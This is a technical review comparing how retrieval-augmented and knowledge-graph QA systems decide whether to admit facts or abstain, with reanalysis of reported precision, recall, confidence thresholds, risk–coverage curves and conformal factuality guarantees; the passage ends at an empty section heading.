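Pororoca answers meteorology questions from a collection of scientific papers and decides whether the model may answer. It comes from the artificial intelligence institute of LNCC, Brazil's national laboratory for scientific computing. Bruno Leonardo Santos Menezes presented the paper on its decision rule, *Evidence-Gated Scientific QA with Explicit Abstention and Page-Level Provenance*, at a conference workshop in April 2026.

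*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes EG-VAR, a system that answers questions about tables. It marks a claim as verified only if Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts a derivation of the claim from recorded tool output. The third system, Explore-over-Graph by El Khatib and Difallah, fills gaps using patterns in the graph.

| System | Decides on | Counts as support | Judge | On failure |
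|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGComplete | One missing edge | A retrieved passage | Language model, plus a fixed formula | Retries twice, then leaves the edge out |
| Pororoca | The whole answer | Passages from scientific papers | Fixed rule with thresholds | Declines to answer |
| EG-VAR | One claim about a table | Recorded tool output and a valid derivation | Proof checker | Revises the proof up to a step limit, then abstains |
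| Explore-over-Graph | Next step along a path | Patterns in the remaining triples | Language model choosing among candidates | Explores further, up to a depth limit |

### What counts as support

IIA-LNCC's *Pororoca* describes a system that searches the abstracts of papers first and then individual passages, favouring recent work. Its answers cite excerpts and page numbers and link to the original files. A page reference is much easier to check than a title alone, but favouring recent papers could make the system miss an older, better source.

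In EG-VAR, a tool runs one of a fixed set of queries on a table, such as looking up a cell or adding up a column. The surrounding program, which the language model can't alter, records the query, the table and the result. This record establishes only what the table contains. Finding "alabama" in a column headed "state", for example, doesn't establish that Alabama has the highest rate of HIV. To draw that conclusion, EG-VAR needs a rule called a lift, which states what facts about the world a given query result stands for. A process built on language models prepares and audits the lifts for each table in advance. If no lift fits the claim, the system can't prove it and abstains.

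A proof can combine several records. For example, the model can establish how many more goals one team scored than another by looking up both figures and subtracting, even if the difference isn't in the table. TGComplete has no comparable step for facts split between two passages.

Explore-over-Graph accepts the weakest support of the four. It begins by asking which relations an entity of this type usually has. If *c* is the type of entity *e*, and F[*c*, *r*] is the number of times entities of that type occur with relation *r*, the score for *r* is its share of the total:

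ψ(*r* | *e*) = F[*c*, *r*] ÷ Σₖ F[*c*, *k*]

Cities usually have a time zone, so the relation is worth trying for Cupertino even if the city's entry lacks one. A second component, the model ComplEx, represents every entity and relation as a list of numbers and learns to give high scores to triples in the graph. It then scores possible tails for (Cupertino, time zone, ?). If nearby cities share Pacific Standard Time, that entity should rank near the top.

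The first component works well when the graph is sparse. On WebQSP with 40% deletion, the type statistics identified the right first relation for 77.9% of questions, compared with 35.0% when using only the relations attached to an entity. Finding the right entity is harder. The correct entity's average rank in ComplEx's list was 2 on the complete graph, 15 with 40% deletion and 51 with 80%. The system can therefore often predict that Cupertino should have a time zone, but it predicts which one much less reliably. A link predictor also returns a best guess when no true answer exists, so it would still rank possible spouses for someone who never married.

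### Who judges

The language model in Explore-over-Graph can't invent an entity, since it only picks from a list, but its memory can still affect the choice. When El Khatib and Difallah replaced the model's choice with ComplEx's top candidate, the score on WebQSP with 40% deletion fell from 77.6 to 69.8. The model may do better because it reads the question or because it already knows the answer, and this comparison doesn't show which. If the list contains both Pacific and Mountain Standard Time, a model that remembers where Cupertino is will pick correctly regardless of the evidence in the graph.

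Pororoca uses a deterministic rule, not the model, to decide whether to allow an answer. The same evidence always leads to the same decision, so an auditor can rerun it. The rule can still be wrong if its thresholds are too low or the relevance scores it depends on are misleading. The rule also permits or blocks an answer before the model writes one, similar to the ratings of sufficient context that Joren and colleagues studied. Even with good passages, the model could still add a remembered detail that doesn't follow from them.

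EG-VAR has the strictest judge. Only one rule can create a verified claim, and it requires a record from an actual tool call. Ren proves that every accepted step of reasoning is valid under the declared assumptions, and that every observation in an accepted proof traces back to a recorded tool call. The second property holds if the proof uses only permitted assumptions, which a separate script can confirm afterwards. Neither property depends on how reliable the language model is.

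Both properties concern the formal statement, and someone has to translate the user's question into it. If the translation is wrong, Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. A mistaken lift or an error in the table can have the same effect. In Ren's tests, EG-VAR, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly answered all 120 unambiguous questions when given correct formal statements prepared in advance. The same model with the same tools but no proof checker got 114 right. When the model had to write the formal statement itself, 84.2% of outcomes were correct with Sonnet and 87.5% with the larger Opus. Translation errors accounted for 3.3% and 1.7%. Most of the other cases were ambiguous questions, faulty reference answers and questions on which the system reached no verified answer.

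Ren also tested whether remembered facts override a source, by changing table entries to contradict common knowledge. One table gave Italy's economic output as 50 dollars. On 20 questions with changes of this size, Sonnet with tools followed the table 16 times and EG-VAR did so every time. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also followed the table every time with tools alone, so a proof checker is not always necessary to keep a model to its source. The checker does add a proof file that a third party can recheck without running the language model again.

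### What happens when the check fails

TGComplete and EG-VAR both allow retries without relaxing the standard. In EG-VAR, Lean's error message goes back to the model, which can revise its proof or call another tool. If it reaches the step limit without an accepted proof, the system abstains. When models wrote the formal statements, the system abstained on 2.5% of questions with Sonnet and 5.0% with Opus. Sonnet gave up before finding a proof on another 4.2%. EG-VAR also has three lower grades of evidence: supported, plausible and speculative. A program can downgrade a claim but never upgrade it, so a conclusion can't rank higher than its weakest premise.

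Pororoca withholds the entire answer. Menezes, quoted in IIA-LNCC's *ICLR 2026* (2026), calls this "a correct and auditable response when evidence is insufficient". It is also more drastic than leaving out one edge, because a user who gets no answer has to start again.

Explore-over-Graph has no step that rejects an edge for lack of a source. If the model judges that the paths found so far don't answer the question, the system searches further from the entities it has reached, up to a depth limit. When the final answer was wrong, the correct one was missing from the explored paths in 84 to 94% of cases, depending on the question set and the amount of deletion. A stronger model choosing among the same paths would therefore not have helped in most failures.

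None of these responses necessarily tells the user which fact was missing. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, propose a system called CERTIFY that does. A language model first breaks the question into the facts it requires. For example, finding out which of two films came out first requires both release dates. CERTIFY then searches for each fact in turn, and a model judges whether a passage states it. To catch mistakes like the one with James II of Cyprus, the system also checks whether the passage is about the right entity, either by using the article's title or by asking the model again. A logical procedure then determines whether the facts found are enough to answer the question, with no further judgment by the model.

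If one release date is missing, CERTIFY gives no answer and reports that date as missing. To test this, Zhang and Sun deleted the deciding fact from the collection, and CERTIFY identified it correctly in 87.6% of the cases they could trace. When CERTIFY found enough to answer, the passages it selected led to correct answers 80.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% when the model read everything the search had returned. However, this process depends on a complete list of required facts. If the model leaves out one of the two dates at the start, the system will not search for it or report it as missing.

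## What does a strict policy lose, and do the final answers suffer?

TGComplete discards many correct facts, yet its final answers are about as accurate as those of GoG, which rejects nothing. Kang and colleagues attribute this mainly to how few answers depended on the filled-in facts.

### Facts kept and facts thrown away

The table covers the two test sets with 40% deletion. An admitted fact counts as correct only if its head, relation and tail all match a deleted triple. The number of correct facts is the number admitted multiplied by the edge precision.

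| System and test set | Facts admitted | Edge precision | Correct facts admitted | Reported edge recall | Facts rejected | Share of rejected facts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoG, CWQ | 507 | 2.6% | about 13 | 8.8% | 0 | – |
| TGComplete, CWQ | 158 | 15.2% | about 24 | 6.5% | 261 | 24.4% |
| GoG, WebQSP | 370 | 13.5% | about 50 | 5.9% | 0 | – |
| TGComplete, WebQSP | 257 | 21.4% | about 55 | 4.7% | 232 | 50.2% |

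On CWQ, TGComplete admits less than a third as many facts as GoG but nearly twice as many correct ones. The gain on WebQSP is smaller. Even under the strict policy, about four in five admitted facts match no deleted triple. Some of these are probably true, because the match misses true facts that are worded differently or that the experimenters did not delete.

TGComplete rejects about 64 correct facts on CWQ and 116 on WebQSP, more than it admits on either dataset. By these counts, it discards roughly 70% of the correct candidates that reach its check. This is an upper estimate of the loss, because some of the rejected facts may duplicate triples still in the graph, and rejecting those loses no information.

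No policy can avoid this kind of loss entirely. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* proves this with a question about when the team of Lou Seal, a baseball mascot, last won the World Series. Suppose the evidence links Lou Seal to the San Francisco Giants but contains nothing about championships. The evidence would be the same whether the answer 2014 were true or false, and only new evidence could separate the two cases. A rule based only on the existing evidence must therefore make the same decision in both, so it will either sometimes keep a false claim or sometimes drop a true one.

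### A recall column that does not add up

In the table, the system with more correct facts has the lower edge recall. One would expect the reverse, because both systems faced the same questions and the same deletions, so edge recall should have the same divisor for both.

Dividing the number of correct facts by the reported recall gives the divisor implied by each figure. On CWQ it is about 150 for GoG and 369 for TGComplete, and on WebQSP it is about 847 and 1,170. None of these is the total number of deleted triples. At the averages Xu and colleagues report for the benchmark, 300 questions would lose about 1,290 triples on CWQ and 4,170 on WebQSP. Dividing by those totals would put every recall figure below 2%.

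Several ways of counting could produce the reported numbers. The two systems follow different routes through the graph, so the divisor for each may be the number of gaps it ran into. Recall may use a looser match than precision, such as the right pair of entities under a different relation. Or precision may count a triple every time a system admits it, while recall counts it once. Kang and colleagues do not say how they counted.

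Their statement that TGComplete has lower recall than GoG is therefore based on a column that nobody can reconstruct from the paper. By simple count, TGComplete recovered more of the deleted facts than GoG, and it would have recovered even more if it had not rejected some of the correct candidates it found.

### Accuracy of the final answers

Exact match is the percentage of the 300 questions in each test set for which a system's answer matches the reference answer. The intervals in the table are 95% confidence intervals for the difference between the systems, in percentage points.

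| Test set | GoG | TGComplete | Difference | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ, 20% deleted | 45.33 | 45.00 | −0.33 | −5.00 to +4.33 | 1.000 |
| CWQ, 40% deleted | 39.33 | 38.33 | −1.00 | −5.67 to +3.33 | 0.776 |
| WebQSP, 20% deleted | 66.33 | 68.00 | +1.67 | −3.00 to +6.67 | 0.597 |
| WebQSP, 40% deleted | 64.00 | 68.33 | +4.33 | −0.01 to +9.00 | 0.085 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that just one of the two systems got right and measures whether the split is more lopsided than chance would produce. None is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so Kang and colleagues claim no detectable loss of accuracy, but they state that this does not mean the systems are equivalent.

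On CWQ with 40% deletion, the strict policy got three fewer questions right, but the interval is compatible with a true loss of 17 questions in 300. To show equivalence, the researchers would have to choose a margin in advance, say two points either way, and find the whole interval inside it, but all four intervals are at least nine points wide. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so an interval of plus or minus two points would require about 1,500 questions, and one of plus or minus one point about 6,000.

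Pooling the four tests would not supply them, because the two deletion levels almost certainly use the same 300 questions from each dataset. The model with no retrieval scored exactly 13.00 at both levels on CWQ and 39.67 at both on WebQSP. Zhang and colleagues also found faulty reference answers throughout both question sets, which would tend to make a real difference between policies harder to detect.

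On WebQSP, the evidence tends to favor TGComplete, and at 40% deletion the interval almost excludes a loss. The main drawback of the check for users is the extra running time.

### Questions about facts that are really missing

Kang and colleagues also ran both systems on the 200 questions about newer facts that Liu and colleagues wrote. The graph lacks a needed relation for 162 of these questions and a needed entity for the other 38. TGComplete answered 14.5% correctly and GoG 13.5%, a difference of two questions (p = 0.845).

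Both systems fail on more than 85% of the questions, which leaves little room for their policies to produce different results. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-v3, the multi-agent system that Liu and colleagues built scored 84.5%, while GoG scored 49.5% with the same model. Their system had an advantage, because they wrote the questions from Wikipedia text. Still, its score shows that text can supply most of the facts the graph lacks here, and that supplying them can greatly improve accuracy. We therefore can't use the near-tie at 14% to estimate how much accuracy a strict policy would lose in a system that finds those facts.

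### How an answer can survive the loss of a fact

A missing fact doesn't change an answer that the pipeline can reach without it. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) represents this in databases by giving each stored fact a variable and each query result a polynomial. Multiplication joins the facts that a derivation needs together, and addition separates alternative derivations.

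In the example of Apple's time zone, let *a* be the triple that places Apple's headquarters in Cupertino, and let *u* be Cupertino's time zone as the model recalled it. Let *b* stand for the two triples that lead through California: Cupertino is in California, and California keeps Pacific time. If the pipeline has both routes, and accepts that a city there shares its state's time zone, the answer "Pacific Standard Time" has the provenance

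*ab* + *au*

Rejecting the unsupported fact means setting *u* to 0:

*ab* + *a* × 0 = *ab*

Setting *u* to 0 leaves *ab*, so the answer survives. If the graph also lacks California's time zone, the provenance is only *au*, so setting *u* to 0 leaves nothing and the answer is lost. The original polynomial factors into *a*(*b* + *u*), which shows that the answer depends on the headquarters triple, *a*, however many routes lead on from Cupertino.

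A plain list of sources would hide this distinction. In an example from Green and colleagues, two query results have the same sources, the records *r* and *s*. The first result has the provenance 2*r*² + *rs*, and the second has 2*s*² + *rs*. An exponent counts how often a derivation uses a record, and the 2 means that two derivations use it that way. If *s* turns out to be unreliable and we set it to 0, the first result keeps 2*r*² and the second disappears. In a talk the same year, Green and colleagues listed deletion propagation and trust conditions as their reasons for studying provenance.

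The same polynomial can also carry confidence scores. One version replaces addition with the larger of two numbers and multiplication with the smaller, so a route is as strong as its weakest fact and an answer is as strong as its best route. If the scores are 0.95 for *a*, 0.9 for *b* and 0.6 for *u*, then *ab* + *au* comes to 0.9, because the doubtful fact *u* does not weaken an answer that has a better route. An answer that depends on *au* alone scores 0.6.

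In the queries this algebra covers, an extra fact can add an answer but never remove one. But a false triple in the context can keep a language model from giving an answer it would otherwise have given. The polynomial shows which answers the facts support, but the model may still give another.

### How many answers depended on a filled-in fact?

Kang and colleagues did a closely related analysis of their logs, without computing polynomials. For every correctly answered question, they rebuilt the graph of real triples the system had gathered and checked whether it contained a path to the answer. If it did, the filled-in facts were redundant, as *u* is in *ab* + *au*. If the path appeared only after they added unsupported facts, the answer was dependent on those facts, as in *au*. If there was still no path, they called the answer non-graph, meaning that the model had supplied it directly.

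| System and test set (40% deleted) | Correct answers | Redundant | Dependent | Non-graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoG, CWQ | 118 | 66.1% | 3.4% | 30.5% |
| TGComplete, CWQ | 115 | 66.1% | 4.3% | 29.6% |
| GoG, WebQSP | 192 | 80.7% | 4.7% | 14.6% |
| TGComplete, WebQSP | 205 | 79.5% | 8.8% | 11.7% |

The paper's main finding is that 95 to 97% of correct answers do not depend on any unsupported fact. Three of the four rows fall in that range, but the figure for TGComplete on WebQSP is 91.2%. There, 18 of 205 correct answers depended on an unsupported fact, compared with 9 of 192 for GoG.

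Oddly, the stricter policy relies more on unsupported facts. This may be partly because a fact counts as unsupported if no passage names both of its entities within 50 words, and nearly half of the facts that TGComplete admitted on WebQSP had no such passage. There is also no separate category for answers that depend on a supported filled-in fact. If the researchers counted those answers as dependent, that would raise TGComplete's share of dependent answers more than GoG's.

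The non-graph answers are independent of unsupported triples only because they came entirely from the model's memory, so they are no better sourced than answers that depend on such triples. On CWQ, real triples led to only about two thirds of the correct answers.

A path also doesn't prove that the system used it. The triples connecting the starting entity to the answer may be unrelated to the question, in which case the label "redundant" is too strong. Looking only at correct answers adds another bias towards redundancy. When deletion removes the only path to an answer and the system fails to repair it, the system will often answer wrongly, and the question is then left out of the table.

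To cover some of those cases, Kang and colleagues took TGComplete's wrong answers and added back every fact it had rejected. The right answer became reachable for 2.7% of them on CWQ and 5.3% on WebQSP, which is five questions in each set. If the system had then answered all five correctly, its score would have risen by 1.7 points. The actual loss could be larger, because accepting a fact early can lead to a new entity and a new search, and the logs include only the searches the system ran.

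An experiment by Xu and colleagues with a larger model, Qwen-1.5-72B, gives the same impression. Turning off GoG's generating step at 40% deletion lowered its score on WebQSP by 1.7 points, similar to the loss on CWQ noted earlier. The loss was larger, at 3.2 points, on the complete WebQSP graph, where no facts had been deleted, so generation also makes up for poor searches.

Some unsupported facts help. One of GoG's correct answers depended on a generated triple stating that Australia is a constitutional monarchy, for which the search found no passage. Kang and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance which unsupported facts will help, so keeping the few useful ones means accepting all the others. This argument is reasonable for a model whose guesses rarely match the missing facts, but it weakens as the model improves, and they acknowledge that they did not test frontier models.

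### Does rejecting facts improve their sourcing?

Any sourcing advantage TGComplete has could come from retrieving its candidates or from rejecting weak ones. To separate these effects, Kang and colleagues built GoG+Verify, a hybrid that applies TGComplete's check to candidates that GoG generates from memory. In the table, the number of supported facts is strict faithfulness multiplied by the number of facts admitted.

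| System and test set (40% deleted) | Facts admitted | Strict faithfulness | Facts supported | No passage found | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoG, CWQ | 507 | 2.28% | about 12 | 89.7% | 39.33 |
| GoG+Verify, CWQ | 54 | 11.11% | 6 | 83.3% | 38.67 |
| TGComplete, CWQ | 155 | 16.77% | 26 | 34.8% | 38.33 |
| GoG, WebQSP | 370 | 3.47% | about 13 | 84.0% | 64.00 |
| GoG+Verify, WebQSP | 85 | 3.53% | 3 | 88.2% | 62.00 |
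| TGComplete, WebQSP | 257 | 11.67% | 30 | 46.7% | 68.33 |

The check removed 89% of GoG's facts on CWQ and 77% on WebQSP. The number of correct answers fell by only two on CWQ and six on WebQSP, which again suggests that most of the discarded facts contributed little to the answers.

Rejection did not make the remaining facts well sourced. Strict faithfulness did not change on WebQSP. On CWQ it rose about fivefold, but the number of supported facts fell from about 12 to 6, so the percentage rose because the total number of facts fell even more. A filter can only remove candidates, and a model working from memory had produced few that any passage supported. With the same check but a different source of candidates, there were 26 supported facts on CWQ and 30 on WebQSP.

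Exact match on WebQSP was also 6.3 points higher for TGComplete than for GoG+Verify. The difference suggests that retrieving evidence may improve the answers even where rejecting facts does not, though the researchers report no significance test for it.

TGComplete's strict faithfulness is 7.4 times GoG's on CWQ and 3.4 times GoG's on WebQSP. These ratios fell to 4.4 and 1.7 when the researchers searched the whole collection for support. The independent judge still rejects most of the facts that TGComplete accepts.

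### Where redundancy should run out

The benchmark makes redundancy more likely than it would be in a sparse graph, because its deletions break the direct path to the answer but leave longer paths intact. A real graph that lacks Cupertino's time zone may well lack the neighbouring facts too.

When an answer depends on a single route, the risk of a gap grows with each fact the route needs. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* shows that the share of correct answers kept by a rule demanding a complete path cannot exceed the share of cases where at least one sufficient path is available. If a route needs *k* facts and each is present independently with probability *c*, the route is complete with probability *c*ᵏ. At 40% deletion, *c* is 0.6, so a two-step route is complete 36% of the time and a three-step route 22%. Adding a second, separate two-step route with the same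 risk would raise the chance of having at least one complete route from 36% to 59%. Real gaps are rarely independent, however. If an entity is missing, as in 38 of the questions that Liu and colleagues wrote, every route through it disappears.

When a fact is missing, a system may also fail to use another available path to the answer. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, removed one triple from one of the shortest paths between each question's topic and its answer. This cut the accuracy of RoG, a system trained to plan paths through the graph, from 76.75% to 65.43% on WebQSP. Deleting a random 20% of all triples reduced it only to 72.15%.

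When the researchers deleted the triple giving Justin Bieber's nationality, the graph still placed his birthplace, London, in Canada. Asked which country he was born in, RoG answered "London" and another system answered "Ontario". In the notation above, *ab* was available and the systems did not use it. The researchers acknowledge that some of the other deleted triples may have had no alternative, so accuracy may have fallen partly because the systems missed available routes and partly because no route existed.

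Their later benchmark, BRINK, removes that ambiguity. In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou and colleagues used an algorithm to find rules in a graph, such as that a parent's other child is a sibling. They then deleted only triples that one of these rules could restore from the triples that remained. Most systems still struggled to recover the answers.

The detours in BRINK can also be weaker evidence than the facts they replace, because BRINK accepts rules that hold in as few as 30% of the cases in the graph. One detour concludes that the budget of *Annie Hall* was in US dollars because the film is American, the United States contains New York, and New York's economic output is measured in dollars. That is a good guess, but the triples do not entail it. A strict policy that applied its standard to whole routes would also have to reject this detour, and the answer would no longer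 be redundant.

Redundancy offers no protection when the facts themselves are the product. Kang and colleagues call TGComplete unsuitable where edge recall is the goal. The obvious case is filling gaps in a knowledge graph for others to use. Each missing triple is then itself a result, with the provenance *u*, and rejecting it leaves a gap that no other route fills. Similarly, in a table of every trial of a drug, each rejected row is a trial the reader never sees. A total computed from that table is even more fragile, because a single omission makes it wrong.

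## Where should the threshold be set, and can it guarantee an error rate?

The confidence threshold for admitting a fact depends on how harmful a false fact is compared with a missing one. If the pipeline has the probability that a fact is true, a short calculation gives the threshold. Usually it has only a score whose relation to that probability is unclear. Developers can then measure how the error rate changes as the pipeline admits fewer facts, or use labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level on average.

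### Weighing a false fact against a missing one

Suppose that using a true fact gains *b*, using a false one loses *L*, and leaving the fact out gains and loses nothing. If the fact is true with probability *p*, the expected value of admitting it is

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is positive when

*p* > *L* ÷ (*b* + *L*)

With *b* = 1 and *L* = 4, the threshold is 0.8. Using a fact with a 0.9 probability of being true yields 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, and using one with a 0.7 probability yields 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5.

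The rule comes from research on classifiers that may refuse to classify. C. K. Chow worked on it in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and in 1970 he analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's version, in which the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct label and *c* for a refusal. The machine should commit when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − *c*, so a refusal penalty of 0.2 also gives a threshold of 0.8. The two versions agree because zero in the scoring above is one fifth of the way from the best outcome (a gain of 1) to the worst (a loss of 4), just as 0.2 is one fifth of the way from 0 to 1.

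The right threshold varies from fact to fact. If the pipeline can reach the answer another way, an extra fact adds little, and lowering *b* to 0.1 with *L* still at 4 raises the threshold to about 0.98. If someone will check the answer before acting on it, *L* is smaller and the threshold falls. Leaving a fact out can also do harm, as when a trial is missing from a table of drug trials. If that harm is *m*, the threshold becomes (*L* − *m*) ÷ (*b* + *L*), which is 0.4 when *b* is 1, *L* is 4 and *m* is 2.

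All of this requires *p* to be a real probability. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are only estimates. TGComplete, for example, applies its hand-set threshold of 0.5 to a score that nobody has matched to a probability.

A model's own confidence ratings have the same problem. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had eleven models list the information each question required and rate their confidence in each item. A model answered only if its average rating reached the threshold. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 only reduced the share of questions answered from 94.5% to 93.7% and increased the accuracy of those answers from 88.5% to 88.8%. At 0.9, the models answered 87.6% of the questions and got 89.7% of those right.

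Comparing the harm of a wrong answer with the benefit of a right one can still guide the choice between such settings. At the 0.9 threshold, about 69% of the abstentions were on questions that the same model got right when it had to answer, and 31% were on questions it got wrong. The model therefore gave up about 2.2 right answers for each error it avoided, so abstaining was worthwhile only if a wrong answer did more than 2.2 times as much harm as a right answer did good.

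### How errors compound

A threshold set for single facts can be too low for an answer that depends on several. If an answer needs three facts, and each independently has a 0.9 chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.9^3, or about 0.73. For that chance to reach 0.9, each fact needs a probability of 0.9^(1/3), or about 0.965.

| Facts in the chain | Chance that all are true, at 0.9 each | Probability each needs for the chain to reach 0.9 |
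|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.949 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.965 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.979 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.990 |

If the penalties of 1 and 4 apply to the final answer, three facts that each just reach 0.8 are not good enough, because they have only a 51% chance of all being true.

The facts in a chain are often not independent. If three facts each have a 0.9 chance of being true, the chance that all three are true can be anywhere from 0.7, if no two are ever wrong together, to 0.9, if they are always wrong together. A model that has confused two people may get several facts about them wrong at once, which moves the chance toward 0.9. The final answer can also be right even if one of the facts is false.

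### Reading a risk–coverage curve

When a score ranks answers but doesn't give a probability, developers can test it on questions with known answers. Each threshold gives a coverage (the share of questions answered) and a selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is useful, also lowers risk. Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve.

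Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) drew such a curve for their system, CoRM-RAG, in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*. They rewrote 3,610 search questions to include a false premise (such as that Michelangelo painted the Mona Lisa), a mistaken belief or an irrelevant remark. A small model scores each retrieved passage by how reliably it should lead to the right answer despite such distortions, and the system declines to answer if no passage reaches the threshold.

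CoRM-RAG was right on 52.6% of the questions when it answered all of them. Dropping the least confident 20% of answers raised accuracy to 62.0%, and keeping only the most confident half raised it to 78.0%. The selective risk, meaning the error rate on the questions it answered, was 47.4%, 38.0% and 22.0% at these three points.

The table subtracts each point from the next to show what was lost at each step. It covers 1,000 questions and assigns a right answer a value of 1.

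| Confidence band | Questions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Worth answering if a wrong answer costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | 200 | 30 | 170 | 15% | 0.18 |
| Next 30% | 300 | 106 | 194 | 35% | 0.55 |
| Top 50% | 500 | 390 | 110 | 78% | 3.5 |

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 4, answering even the top half of the questions gives a slightly negative total (390 − 440 = −50), so the system should answer fewer than half. If the penalty is 0.3, it should answer 80%. The counts are approximate because they assume that raising the threshold leaves the remaining answers unchanged, but CoRM-RAG also removes weak passages from the questions it still answers, which can change those answers.

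A standard ranker that scores passages by relevance produced a nearly flat curve on the same questions, so declining to answer when that score is low removes right and wrong answers in about equal proportion. CoRM-RAG's curve is much steeper, but some errors remained even in the tenth of questions with the highest scores. Its score also predicts whether the model will answer correctly, not whether the passage entails the answer, so a passage can score well because the model can answer correctly without it.

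### Two systems that rank by evidence

*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) measures support directly by classifying a set of passages as supporting a proposed answer, refuting it or being insufficient to do either. A small model rates each passage separately, and a second model combines the ratings with measures of disagreement and uncertainty. The test had 4,026 examples built from multi-step questions, some with a necessary passage removed or the answer altered. Risk here means the share of accepted answers that the passages do not support.

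| Method | Risk at 30% coverage | Risk at 50% coverage | Risk at 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest passage rating | 31.8% | 40.5% | 53.4% |
| Average passage rating | 25.9% | 37.8% | 53.5% |
| SURE-RAG | 16.4% | 36.0% | 54.6% |

SURE-RAG has a large advantage at 30% coverage and none at 70%. The mix of examples may explain this. If only a third of the examples have full support, any system that accepts 70% of them must have a risk of at least 52%, however well it ranks them.

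Adjusting SURE-RAG's scores to match observed frequencies reduced its average calibration error from 3.0 to 2.0 percentage points but left the risk at 30% coverage almost unchanged, at 16.7%. A risk–coverage curve depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration matters for the cost rule because that rule requires a probability.

Qiu and colleagues also removed parts of SURE-RAG one at a time. The full system had a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the three labels) of 0.895. Removing the measures of disagreement, conflict or claim coverage did not lower it. Removing the retrieval scores lowered it to 0.837, and replacing them with scores from an ordinary keyword search lowered it about as much, to 0.835. The original retrieval scores came from the construction of the benchmark, so the gain from them would probably not carry over to real use. On a separate test of naturally occurring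 hallucinations, SURE-RAG detected unsafe answers much less well than GPT-4o (an F1 of 0.33 against 0.74).

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) makes a weaker case for abstaining than it first appears to. Its pipeline splits a scientific claim or question into necessary conditions and checks each one with an entailment model. The pipeline's confidence is the largest gap between support and contradiction on any critical condition. The paper reports that abstaining often halves the error rate.

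However, on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the first abstentions raised the error rate for all six models tested. Flan-T5's error rate was 44.0% when it answered every question, 45.1% at 90% coverage and 46.3% at 80%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 65.0%, 67.5% and 65.6%. Flan-T5's error rate did fall at lower coverage, since it averaged 38.9% over the whole curve. Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that tightening the threshold cannot raise the error rate if less confident answers are wrong at least as often as more confident ones. The least confident PubMedQA answers evidently did not meet that condition.

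In an ablation with the evidence check turned off, the system gave every claim in the other dataset, SciFact, the same default label and scored 100%. That score is possible only if every test claim had that label, so the SciFact runs seem to have contained a single class, presumably claims with insufficient evidence, and can't show how well the system separates good answers from bad. On PubMedQA, treating each question as a single condition reduced the error rate at 80% coverage from about 66% to 47%, so splitting the questions up appears to have increased errors there.

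Their scoring also leaves out any gain from a right answer. Because abstaining carries no penalty, the best policy under that scoring is never to answer, so the rule above includes the gain *b*.

### Setting a threshold with conformal filtering

A risk–coverage curve describes past questions. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching error rates to predictions, can extend the result to new questions if they resemble the old ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it to text by removing doubtful claims from a model's answer. The procedure has four steps:

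1. A model answers *n* calibration questions. A program splits each answer into claims and gives every claim a confidence score, and annotators mark which claims a chosen reference entails.
2. For each answer *i*, the program finds the lowest safe threshold, *r*ᵢ. At this threshold and every higher one, the reference entails all the claims that remain.
3. The program sorts the *n* thresholds and picks one as the cutoff, q̂, according to the target error rate α.
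4. When the model answers a new question, the program removes every claim that scores below q̂.

Suppose an answer has a true claim scoring 0.9, a false one scoring 0.6 and another true one scoring 0.4. The lowest threshold that removes the false claim is just above 0.6, which also removes the true claim scoring 0.4.

The cutoff in step 3 is

q̂ = the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ

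where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 calibration answers and a target error rate of 10%, this is ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest of the 99 thresholds.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration questions and the new question carries no information. The new answer has a lowest safe threshold of its own, which nobody knows. Among all 100 thresholds it is equally likely to take any rank, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case q̂ is high enough to remove every false claim. More generally,

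1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is correct) ≤ 1 − α + 1 ÷ (*n* + 1)

The upper bound also requires that raising the threshold can only remove claims. With 99 examples, the probability is then between 90% and 91%. The smallest error rate that 99 examples can support is 1%.

This guarantee covers whole answers, so it already accounts for errors compounding across claims. If an answer has 20 independent claims, each needs about a 99.5% chance of being true for all 20 to be true 90% of the time. Using GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto kept most of the claims while raising the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% on short biographies, from 78% to 93% on search questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems.

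The method doesn't require a source for each new fact. Mohri and Hashimoto scored claims partly by how often each one recurred when the model answered the same question again, so a fact that the model recalls consistently can pass without a supporting passage. The method uses the reference only during calibration, so an auditor would still have no source to check for the new fact.

### Empty answers count as correct

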